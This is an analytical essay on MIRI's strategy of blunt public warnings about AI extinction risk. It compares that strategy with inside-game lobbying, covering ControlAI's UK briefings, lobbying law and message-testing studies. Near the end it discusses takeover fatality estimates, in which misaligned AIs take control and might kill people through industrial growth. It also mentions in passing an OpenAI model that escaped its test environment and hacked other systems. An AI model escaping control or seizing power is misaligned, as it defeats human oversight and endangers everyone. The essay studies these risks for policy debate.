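Akash was sympathetic to MIRI's candour but worried mainly that it might write excellent material that never reached policymakers and national security staff, who, he said, often read only what bears directly on their work or comes from someone they respect. MIRI might also spend its time answering the doubts of people around it in the San Francisco Bay Area, such as libertarians and employees of AI companies, when officials in Washington had different ones. He recommended talking regularly with the intended readers to learn which points confused them or left them unconvinced.

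Duleba at first referred Akash's questions to the governance team under Lisa Thiergart. When he pressed, Duleba divided the problem into making good material and delivering it. MIRI was recruiting test readers from the audiences it wanted to reach, so that the material would suit them. She wrote that there were several approaches to delivery, most of which the communications team would hand off to others. The team itself aimed for wide reach among intelligent general readers. Akash asked again how MIRI would get its work in front of officials, and Duleba declined to give more detail.

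Of the results she said she hoped to see by the end of 2024, the most important to her were probably reports from people in MIRI's network that its materials had been useful in their policy conversations. When Akash listed ways the plan could fail, she agreed with all of them.

Letting other groups take MIRI's arguments to officials makes sense for a small team. Another reader described a similar division of labour, in which MIRI builds general public support, groups such as PauseAI organise active supporters, and ControlAI lobbies. But MIRI then hears officials' objections second-hand, if at all, so it learns more slowly which explanations work.

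### The limits on lobbying

The reason for this division is partly legal. A member of MIRI's communications team, answering a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that MIRI does some work in Washington but that its status as a 501(c)(3) charity limits it.

The tax code, quoted in *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012), allows such a charity to try to influence legislation only if this is "no substantial part" of its activities. The charity can instead choose a test under section 501(h) that counts only money. According to *You Said What??!* (2026), a set of training slides, a charity that chooses this test may spend up to 20 per cent of its costs on lobbying, and up to 5 per cent on grassroots lobbying (urging the public to press legislators). The permitted share shrinks as a charity's budget grows. Charities that do not choose this test must also count staff time and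 effort, and the slides give 3 to 5 per cent of activities as a safe rule of thumb.

These limits leave MIRI a lot of room, because research, public education and communication about broad principles do not count as lobbying. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Know Your Rights* argues that the restrictions are much narrower than many nonprofits believe, but notes that charities may not take part in election campaigns. Duleba could therefore ask readers to vote with extinction risk in mind, but MIRI could not tell them whom to vote for. A MIRI employee may also explain to a senator why superintelligence is dangerous without using up the lobbying allowance, which applies once the employee asks the senator to support a particular bill. The law explains why MIRI leaves campaigns for legislation to others, but gives it no reason to rely on them to explain the danger.

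### ControlAI's briefings of UK lawmakers

The closest test of MIRI's theory comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group that briefs legislators on the risk of extinction from AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the early results. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also held eight meetings with staff only.

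ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. García Martínez wrote to members without an introduction, followed up persistently and offered a 45-minute briefing, which she usually gave with a colleague. At the end of each briefing, she asked the member to support a public statement.

Her findings support Akash's worry. About 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A member of the Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Almost nobody had time to research AI, so offices like these are unlikely to find MIRI's website on their own.

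She also found that persuasion depended on who made the claim. When she asserted that AI could cause extinction, listeners asked how, and she felt she lacked the authority to convince them. She did better by handing them the 2023 statement and letting them read the signatories' names. This supports MIRI's view that it can do without most AI experts, since a few famous ones were enough to start a serious conversation. But it also suggests that officials may first accept the danger on authority and understand it only later, if ever.

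One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support the campaign, although some staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". In her 2026 update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she counted 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 14 of them for staff alone. By then the campaign had more than 100 supporters, of whom the first ten had been the hardest to recruit. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and growth sped up. This is roughly the pattern a shift in the Overton window should produce in a parliament, because each signature makes the next less risky.

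lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they declared the conflict of interest. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat in Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. With roughly three full-time staff, ControlAI had gained about 94 supporters a year, which put it among the fastest of the nine UK campaigns they compared.

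These rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. If a campaigner writes to 300 lawmakers, 100 accept a meeting and a third of those sign, her success rate is 33 per cent among those she met but only 11 per cent among those she approached. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have signed anyway. García Martínez attributed part of the growth to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Her figures show that a small team can find dozens of willing lawmakers, but we cannot tell from them what an average lawmaker would do after a briefing.

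The statement's demands were also weaker than MIRI's. It cited the 2023 statement on extinction, praised specialised AI, warned that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and called on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign it without believing that AI will probably kill everyone or wanting a worldwide halt.

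### From supporters to law

One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said they could go home fully aware of the danger and still not know what to do. García Martínez has since tried to suggest practical steps earlier in the conversation. MIRI's claim that understanding leads to strong law does not account for how little a single lawmaker controls.

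Some supporters in Parliament did act. In March 2026 a cross-party group in the Commons proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's input. The power resembles a national version of MIRI's off-switch, but lgonza noted in May that the House had not yet considered the amendment. In July Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading a push for that recognition through ControlAI.

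Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. By September, there were bills with this aim in both Britain and the United States (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). But Sobel's is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

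So far the British campaign has not turned political will into law. ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills get time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, according to lgonza and a co-author, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with industry and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. García Martínez, answering readers on LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025), observed that the Labour government cared more about economic growth than about losing control of AI. In October 2026, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

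Even after a British ban, the major powers would still have to take the last step and reach an agreement. ControlAI has begun similar briefings in Canada, Germany and the United States, and one employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. The method depends on legislators who answer strangers' emails and can criticise their own government in public. It is much harder to see how a campaign group could use it in China, which would have to agree to any worldwide halt.

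## Choosing between blunt speech and the inside game

During Gretta Duleba's first year as communications manager, several people told her that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay well within the Overton window, and build up status and credibility rather than risk any by seeming weird. They were recommending the inside game, in which advocates seek influence within governments and AI companies through access, credibility and compromise. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the AI safety movement has historically worked mostly this way, behind the scenes. MIRI considered the advice and rejected it.

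### The case for the inside game

Some advocates of the inside game share many of MIRI's beliefs. One is Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *We're Not Ready*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop making general AI more capable, building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and working on new algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable general AI. He thought the world might need to spend decades either paused or moving forward in small steps.

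Karnofsky expected a campaign for this pause to produce a flawed version of it, so he did not campaign. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but let companies go on improving chips and algorithms, and progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Badly enforced rules might drive the most careful people out of AI development while the least careful raced ahead.

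He thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if the US legislature passed it with broad public support, even without international enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it, though he called both judgements guesses.

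Karnofsky worked on responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and which protections it must have before it goes further. The company pauses if it lacks those protections. Karnofsky hoped that people with very different views could accept this. Someone who finds the risk far-fetched gives up little by promising to pause if the danger appears, and someone who expects safety research to keep up can promise the same. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, since people could revise the conditions later. He also thought good AI regulation would be very hard to design, so he wanted somebody to try a first version and learn from its faults.

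In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar case. He believed that even early policies, such as Anthropic's, meaningfully reduced the risk by making protective measures more urgent and by making a pause more likely if a company could not put those measures in place quickly enough. Neither he nor Karnofsky thought voluntary policies could replace regulation. Karnofsky admitted that governments might treat the policies as sufficient and do nothing more, but argued that the companies' own rules would serve as a minimum where voters wanted strict laws and would be a major gain where they did not.

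Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader wondered how much this had influenced his preference for company policies over an immediate pause. His arguments do not depend on his finances, but the inside game makes such ties more common because it involves working closely with AI companies.

A newer defence concerns SB 1047, a California bill that, roughly speaking, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The state legislature weakened and passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defended the bill in the discussion of Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thought it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, although it did far less than he would want from regulation. He argued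 that a stricter version would have been easier to attack and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked which opponents would have supported the bill if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

Shlegeris's question is hard for MIRI to answer when applied to an ordinary bill. The deciding votes usually belong to people who find the bill slightly too strong, and making it stronger loses their votes. MIRI has to reply that blunt speech changes what those people want over a longer period.

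### Technical evidence for regulators and companies

Lisa Thiergart, who dissented from the January 2024 ranking, preferred technical arguments aimed at regulators and companies, which fits neither approach neatly. She wrote in a footnote to MIRI's update that this would have meant hiring more empirical researchers and using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks.

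She wanted organisations outside the AI companies, such as MIRI, to help work out how regulators could use safety measurements. This would address a weakness of company safety policies. A company that sets its own danger thresholds has an incentive to choose ones it can meet, and a regulator who relies on the company's research cannot easily tell whether it has.

Thiergart's approach does not require anyone to hide a belief, because a technical report can describe extinction as plainly as a newspaper article can. In MIRI's view, its main disadvantage is that it needs time and progress in a science that has moved slowly. MIRI later followed part of her advice. Its Technical Governance Team wrote a detailed technical draft agreement for officials, though the draft is meant to make a halt possible, not to improve safety standards for continued development.

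### MIRI's reasons for bluntness

In MIRI's May 2024 strategy, Duleba gave three reasons for speaking bluntly. One was that many other organisations were already building coalitions and trading concessions. She wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI could therefore fill a gap in the debate by speaking candidly.

This reason can hold even if the inside game works well, provided that the first blunt organisation adds more than another diplomatic one would. The reason has weakened since 2024 because PauseAI and ControlAI now make similar arguments in public, and legislators in Britain and the United States have introduced bills against superintelligence.

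Duleba's next reason was that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. In the online discussion, MIRI added that most people automatically discount political speech once they recognise it, and that speaking differently might avoid this.

People also tend to dismiss warnings of disaster. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that people are regularly told to worry about something unlikely because the consequences would be enormous, and that they learn to ignore such claims. Soares replied that advocates bring this on themselves when they talk about tiny risks despite believing the risk is large. Saying that the risk is large would clear up that misunderstanding, but a listener who has heard many confident predictions of doom may discount another.

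Duleba thought her last reason was probably the most important. MIRI's proposals are so drastic that she thought "nothing but the full unvarnished message" would motivate anyone to adopt them. For example, an official who has heard only that criminals might misuse chatbots has no reason to let foreign inspectors into the country's data centres. This is a strong argument for bluntness when the goal is a halt but a weak one when the goal is a smaller measure, since a legislator can support safety reports without expecting the end of the world.

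MIRI accepted that in the short term people might discount what it said or stop inviting it to meetings, but it expected to keep a reputation for honesty and a simple agenda. Duleba acknowledged that MIRI was fairly new to policy and was probably making some mistakes. A reputation for honesty may take years to become useful, but MIRI rejects slower strategies because it doubts there is that much time left.

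MIRI speaks and writes bluntly, but its communications team decided not to invest in protests, demonstrations or grassroots advocacy. It made this choice because it did not think it would be especially good at them and other groups were making progress. Some staff members protest as individuals.

### The approaches compared

| | MIRI's blunt speech | The inside game |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A worldwide halt | Lower risk now, and precedents for stricter rules later |
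| Audience | Policymakers, their advisers and the public | Officials and company leaders who will keep talking to the advocate |
| Demand | The whole halt, with an off-switch as preparation | What a broad coalition will accept, such as safety reports or conditional pauses |
| Tone | Direct about extinction | Diplomatic and adapted to the listener |
| View of compromise | Bargaining weakens a law until it no longer works | Bargaining is how laws pass, and later laws can go further |
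| Sign of failure | People hear the message and dismiss it | Measures pass, but companies build dangerous systems anyway |

Failure is easier to miss in the inside game. Each new law or company policy looks like progress, and advocates may not learn that it was too weak until a disaster happens. A blunt campaigner gets a faster response, but can explain away a bad response as a short-term effect of honesty.

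### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a halt is worth 100 points and doing nothing is worth zero. If blunt speech has a 5 per cent chance of producing a halt, its expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 points. If the inside game has a 60 per cent chance of producing a partial measure worth 20 points, such as mandatory safety tests, its expected value is 0.60 × 20 = 12 points.

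If only a halt can prevent disaster, the partial measure is worth nothing, and so is the inside game, however often it succeeds. Blunt speech is still worth 5 points, so it becomes the better choice.

The two strategies are equally good when the partial measure is worth 5 / 0.60, or about 8.3 points. An advocate who is unsure whether the measure would help can assign a probability q that it is worth 20 points, and assume it is otherwise worth nothing. The inside game is then worth 12q, which beats blunt speech when q is above about 42 per cent. With these numbers, Karnofsky and MIRI could agree about the danger and about each strategy's chance of success, and still choose differently because they disagree about how much partial measures are worth.

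A partial measure might also set a precedent that makes a later halt more likely. If the measure does nothing by itself but adds ten percentage points to the chance of a halt, the inside game is worth 0.60 × 0.10 × 100 = 6 points, slightly more than blunt speech. But officials who pass a weak law may decide that they have dealt with the problem, which would make a halt less likely.

### Backlash and polarisation

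In the example so far, blunt speech at worst achieves nothing. A commenter on MIRI's strategy objected that blunt speech could also do harm, by provoking a backlash or making AI risk a partisan issue. He argued that people who recommend careful language presumably know that audiences discount political speech, and recommend careful language anyway. He wanted MIRI to weigh the disadvantages of being blunt.

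Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked him whether he had a specific expert in mind who thought bluntness was a bad strategy here. Bensinger described slowly building connections and political capital as "a strategy adapted to a particular range of situations and goals". He thought AI was different because the danger is counterintuitive, the stakes are nearly as high as possible, the subject is not very polarised, and several countries would have to act with unprecedented speed. He invited arguments that a cautious approach would still be best if MIRI was right about the danger.

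The commenter named no one, but said he was thinking of people who had long worked on AI in Washington. He expected AGI to take longer than MIRI did, thought doom less likely, and had more faith in forceful government action, so he thought it was a bad gamble to choose a strategy with a wide range of possible outcomes. He also doubted that the danger was so counterintuitive, since films had conveyed the basic idea for years. If the subject was not yet polarised, he saw that as a reason to take more care.

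Much of this disagreement follows from each side's estimate of the danger. Someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival can lose at most 10 percentage points to a backlash, while someone who puts the chance at 80 per cent can lose up to 80. Bensinger's reply is therefore a good defence of the strategy only for people who already share MIRI's pessimism.

Polarisation should worry MIRI because it wants a halt that can last for decades. If one American party adopted the halt as its cause, the other might cancel it after the next election. A lapse of a few years in a reporting rule would do less damage than the same lapse in a halt.

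Some evidence suggests that AI regulation had not divided American voters along party lines by mid-2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86 per cent of all respondents wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. This is encouraging for MIRI's smaller request, but people often support a precaution in a poll before they have heard its drawbacks.

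### Candour and compromise

Conjecture, an AI safety company, attacked the inside game on moral grounds. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe (2023) described people who want AGI progress to stop, decide this is infeasible, and publicly support only what they consider achievable. They said hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, even if every statement is true.

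Leahy and Gabe also complained that when they asked politicians and investors for a moratorium, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They blamed colleagues who loudly supported responsible scaling policies but kept quiet about wanting to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used such a policy to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position. Leahy and Gabe told people who felt trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window". If many people hold a view but each waits for others to say it, whoever speaks first looks isolated.

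One reader objected that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. A person who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. Karnofsky's post meets this standard, since he told readers he would pause AI if it were up to him and then explained why he was working on something else. In another discussion of *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, a commenter disputed that the people under attack were hiding anything. He wrote that many of them think policies other than a pause can bring the risk of extinction below 10 per cent.

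In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, the policy worker OliviaJ agreed that unstated beliefs distort the debate and make honesty harder for everyone else. But she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She used to make much the same complaint, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after she moved to Washington.

Candour about one's beliefs and refusal to compromise are therefore separate choices. An advocate can tell a senator that AI will probably kill everyone and that the world should stop building it, and still ask for a vote on safety reports. MIRI has chosen both, but the arguments for honesty support only the candour. The refusal to compromise has to rest on the claim that partial measures do not help enough.

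### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares renewed the argument in June 2025, three months before he and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers. He urged people, especially those working in policy, to state their real concerns about AI. He described naming the main problem plainly as courage, and wrote that people could do it politely. An advocate could tell a senator what they believed, offer to explain why, and meanwhile cooperate where their interests overlapped. This approach allows more cooperation than MIRI's 2024 strategy suggests.

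Soares thought that if advocates seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years.

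His main evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said he had no time. People with a distant personal connection to the authors also responded well. Most famous people who received unsolicited emails did not reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so publicly.

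These responses show that respected people were willing to publicly endorse a blunt book. They are weaker evidence that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody sent a milder book to a similar group. Congress's silence also matters, because MIRI needs legislators to act in public.

Soares and a friend who had helped write SB 1047 drew opposite conclusions from its failure. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial even in its weak form. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger. Senator Ted Cruz complained that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance complained that it would protect established companies from new ones. Both were treating AI as an ordinary industry. Soares asked why the bill's supporters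 would request annual reports if they really expected everyone to die. He suspected that politicians notice this kind of mismatch and distrust it.

He admitted that the veto could not settle the matter, since each of them saw it as support for what he already believed. When Shlegeris challenged him, Soares recalled telling the drafters that a more explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate. Another commenter preferred a strong, clear bill or none, and thought even no bill would have been better than what happened.

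Shlegeris and Soares also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris gave almost all the credit to the growing abilities of AI systems. Soares answered that congressional staff had already responded well to him in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates had spent years making Washington more receptive. Both explanations fit the facts, because AI systems improved during the same years that the advocates were speaking out. Soares's friend later said that the endorsements didn't quite fit the friend's model of what politicians would accept, but added that success in 2025 did not show that courage would have worked in 2023.

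Another objection was that a call to "stop" AI was too vague. A commenter who put the chance of catastrophe at about 25 per cent compared it with Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's regime. They had a good case, but much depended on what replaced the regime. He thought a coalition to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, so he wanted to say exactly what he was asking of it. The draft agreement that MIRI published later that year partly addresses this concern because it describes the halt in detail, but a coalition campaigning for a halt need not adopt MIRI's version.

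### Experiments on radical groups

Researchers who study social movements have asked whether a radical group helps the moderates on its own side by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harms them by discrediting the whole movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change.

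Each participant first read about an activist group. The researchers varied its aims and its methods independently, so that either could be moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Participants then read about a second, moderate climate group, described the same way to everyone, and rated their support for it.

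Radical methods increased support for the moderate group. Average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment and, on a different scale, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment. Both increases equal about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between participants. Support for the wider cause did not fall. The researchers' analysis suggested that the moderates' methods looked less extreme beside the radical ones, which made people identify more with the moderates.

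Radical aims did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they did reduce support for the radical group. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's average rating was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical. Radical methods caused a smaller drop.

MIRI combines a radical aim with conventional methods, and in these experiments that combination brought the moderates no extra support. We should therefore be cautious about the popular idea that MIRI helps diplomatic groups simply by making them look reasonable. Participants only read two descriptions, one after the other, so the results do not rule out a slower effect in which years of public discussion make a halt seem less strange. Simpson and colleagues noted that this design encourages people to contrast the groups, whereas opponents in real politics may persuade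 the public that the moderates and radicals are the same people.

### Tests of messages about AI

Newer studies have tested messages about AI itself. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults that the Social Change Lab, a research group, ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100.

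This result is a problem for anyone hoping to build a mass movement around the risk of extinction. It is less of a problem for MIRI, which does not organise protests and mainly wants officials to understand the danger. But MIRI also expects voters to press their representatives, which requires some willingness to act. A person can believe a warning and still see nothing useful to do about it, as one British parliamentarian told ControlAI.

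The order in which a message makes its points may matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The most effective story worked with all four groups. It started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe.

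These groups responded to a case for safety guardrails, so their reactions don't show that the same story would win support for a halt. The findings support starting with familiar problems, as the hostile commenter had advised MIRI to do in 2024, but the story can still end with extinction, so nobody has to hide that danger. MIRI's supporters feared this approach would blur the message, and a focus group cannot show whether listeners later remember the catastrophe or only the part about jobs.

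### Whether the two approaches help each other

Different groups can pursue both strategies at once. In the invented example, suppose blunt speech still has a 5 per cent chance of producing a halt and, if there is no halt, the inside game still has a 60 per cent chance of producing a measure worth 20 points. Together the strategies are worth 5 + 0.95 × 0.60 × 20 = 16.4 points, more than either alone.

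If blunt speech cuts the inside game's chance of success from 60 to 40 per cent, the total falls to 12.6 points, barely more than the 12 points the inside game would earn alone. If the chance drops below about 37 per cent, the blunt campaign does more harm than good. But if partial measures are worthless, reducing that chance does no harm, so MIRI and its critics can disagree about the harm even when they agree that bluntness hinders the inside game.

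Karnofsky was unsure whether he should campaign for any particular policy himself, but thought someone should try, because the attempt would show how far the public could be mobilised. PauseAI makes the stronger claim that the inside game cannot succeed without public pressure. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI at a conference that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support.

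The approaches can also damage each other. Leahy and Gabe's experience suggests that moderates hurt the blunt campaign when they describe their policy as the sensible middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing, because this makes the moratorium look extreme. Conversely, the actions of a few people can discredit everyone who talks about extinction. OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the man linked to a later attack had apparently posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online chat. PauseAI and AI safety insiders condemned that attack, but some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it.

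In the experiments, radical methods helped the moderates, but those moderates had no visible connection to the radicals. AI safety groups know one another, share funders and use the same online forums, which makes it easier for an opponent to treat them as one movement. MIRI's decision to stay out of protests gives it some protection from this, and groups that work inside government have a similar reason to keep their distance from MIRI.

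An organisation can also combine parts of both approaches. In Britain, ControlAI spoke openly about extinction but did not ask lawmakers for a worldwide halt. Its campaign has shown that an organisation can speak openly without losing access to backbenchers, but it has not shown that this combination can produce a law.

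## Deciding how strongly to state the danger

An advocate who chooses to be blunt still has to decide how certain to sound. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but that is a forecast, not an established fact, and an advocate can overstate it even in plain language.

### The writing rules

Mitchell Howe joined MIRI's communications team in 2024 after nineteen years as a teacher. That December he set out the team's rules for writing in MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*. In shortened form, they are:

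- Speak plainly, even if this costs some respectability. Sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, and avoid euphemisms and needlessly academic language.
- Say only what you believe. Do not just repeat what you have heard or invent explanations, label conjectures as conjectures, and express uncertainty.
- Do not knowingly use weak or flawed arguments, and search your own work for them.
- Ask for what you think the world needs, no more and no less, and do not haggle.
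- Do not hide your intentions or rely on a plan that works only if people react to other people's reactions as you expect.
- Do not write for applause.
- Leave out tribal politics, including phrases that might make readers think of their party.

Howe wanted MIRI to sound as alarmed as the facts justify "and no more", and he asked it to speak plainly and state its uncertainty.

He did not fully keep to this. Later in the post he wrote that water flows downhill, that a large enough pile of enriched uranium will go critical, and that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. People have confirmed the first two statements many times, but nobody has built such an AI. A newcomer could not tell from the wording that the last statement is a forecast.

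Howe also worried that readers would mistake lively writing for marketing and discount it. A writer who expects readers to discount a warning is tempted to exaggerate it. Howe's rules forbid exaggeration, so MIRI has to accept that some readers will come away less worried than it is.

### Softeners and doubts

A softener is a phrase that makes a claim easier to hear without telling the reader anything true about what the writer believes. Suppose a writer is 95 per cent sure that a certain kind of AI would kill everyone, and writes that it "may raise significant safety challenges". Readers will think she sees a modest risk, and they would get a more accurate idea of her view if she cut the softener.

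The arguments for a blunt tone justify cutting words that only soften a claim, but not doubts the writer actually holds, because those are part of her view. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that many people would survive, and writes that the AI will kill everyone, readers will think she is more certain than she is.

Joking makes it harder to tell how sure a writer is. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. Kraus described the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke. Howe wrote that MIRI needs people to take its words at face value, and a half-joking announcement of doom does not meet that standard.

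An organisation also has to speak for people who disagree with one another. Duleba summed up the general view at MIRI as "we mostly just expect to die". In the online discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy, however, a staff member thought that some colleagues put the chance of doom significantly lower, and did not expect them to say that AI will kill everyone by default.

### Whether everyone would die

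The clearest test of these rules is Duleba's statement in the 2024 strategy that policymakers must understand that "building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone, including their children". By writing "misaligned", Duleba sets aside the possibility that developers give the AI the right goals, but still claims that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and that nobody would survive.

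Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought AI takeover was a serious danger but disputed that it would kill literally everyone. He argued that AIs that controlled the world could use resources far beyond Earth. They would lose almost nothing by keeping humans alive, so even a very weak reason to spare people might be enough.

He suggested two such reasons. The AIs might be slightly kind, much as people spend a small share of their wealth on protecting wild animals. Or they might spare humans as part of a trade, for instance because they expected to meet aliens who would offer something in return for human survival. Greenblatt included acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each work out the bargain they would have struck and then keep to it.

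In the discussion of MIRI's strategy, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took full control, there would be a 20 per cent chance of human extinction and a 50 per cent chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something at least as bad.

He later explained similar figures step by step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In his account, the main danger is industrial growth. AIs that did not care about people might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. Keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

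Greenblatt guessed an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gave a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing one another and could not risk any delay. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70 per cent.

After some adjustments, he put the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15 per cent. He added about 4 points for AIs that actively wanted to kill people and about 5 for killing during the takeover, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expected about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half of humanity.

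Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but his arithmetic makes it easier to see where others disagree with him. One reader of the essay put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that making an AI care about actual humans would require so much of alignment to go right that such an AI would not have taken over. If we replace Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 15, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from 68 per cent to 12.

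A MIRI staff member held a view closer to this reader's, giving about even odds that the AI would not keep any long-term record of human brains. If it did keep records to trade, they put the chance that aliens would buy them and that a flourishing human civilisation would result at less than 1 per cent.

Soares had been less definite, writing that he did not rule out with high confidence a small future for humanity on a converted asteroid, in an alien zoo or even around a star. He had not thought much about which was most likely, because he cared far more about losing everything else humanity might have done with the universe. Greenblatt concluded that MIRI's leaders did not really believe that literally everyone would die.

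Another commenter replied that someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of an event can reasonably say that it "will" happen. The answer was that MIRI's sentence would be honest if its leaders put the chance of everyone dying after a takeover above 75 per cent, but that they probably did not. A MIRI staff member then set a stricter standard, saying they would not be comfortable claiming that AI is going to kill everyone if they gave even a 10 per cent chance to humanity getting a small future of the kind Soares described. They thought the real chance was far lower. MIRI's defender and its critics agreed that such a sentence needs high confidence, but disagreed about whether the evidence justifies that confidence and whether MIRI's leaders have it.

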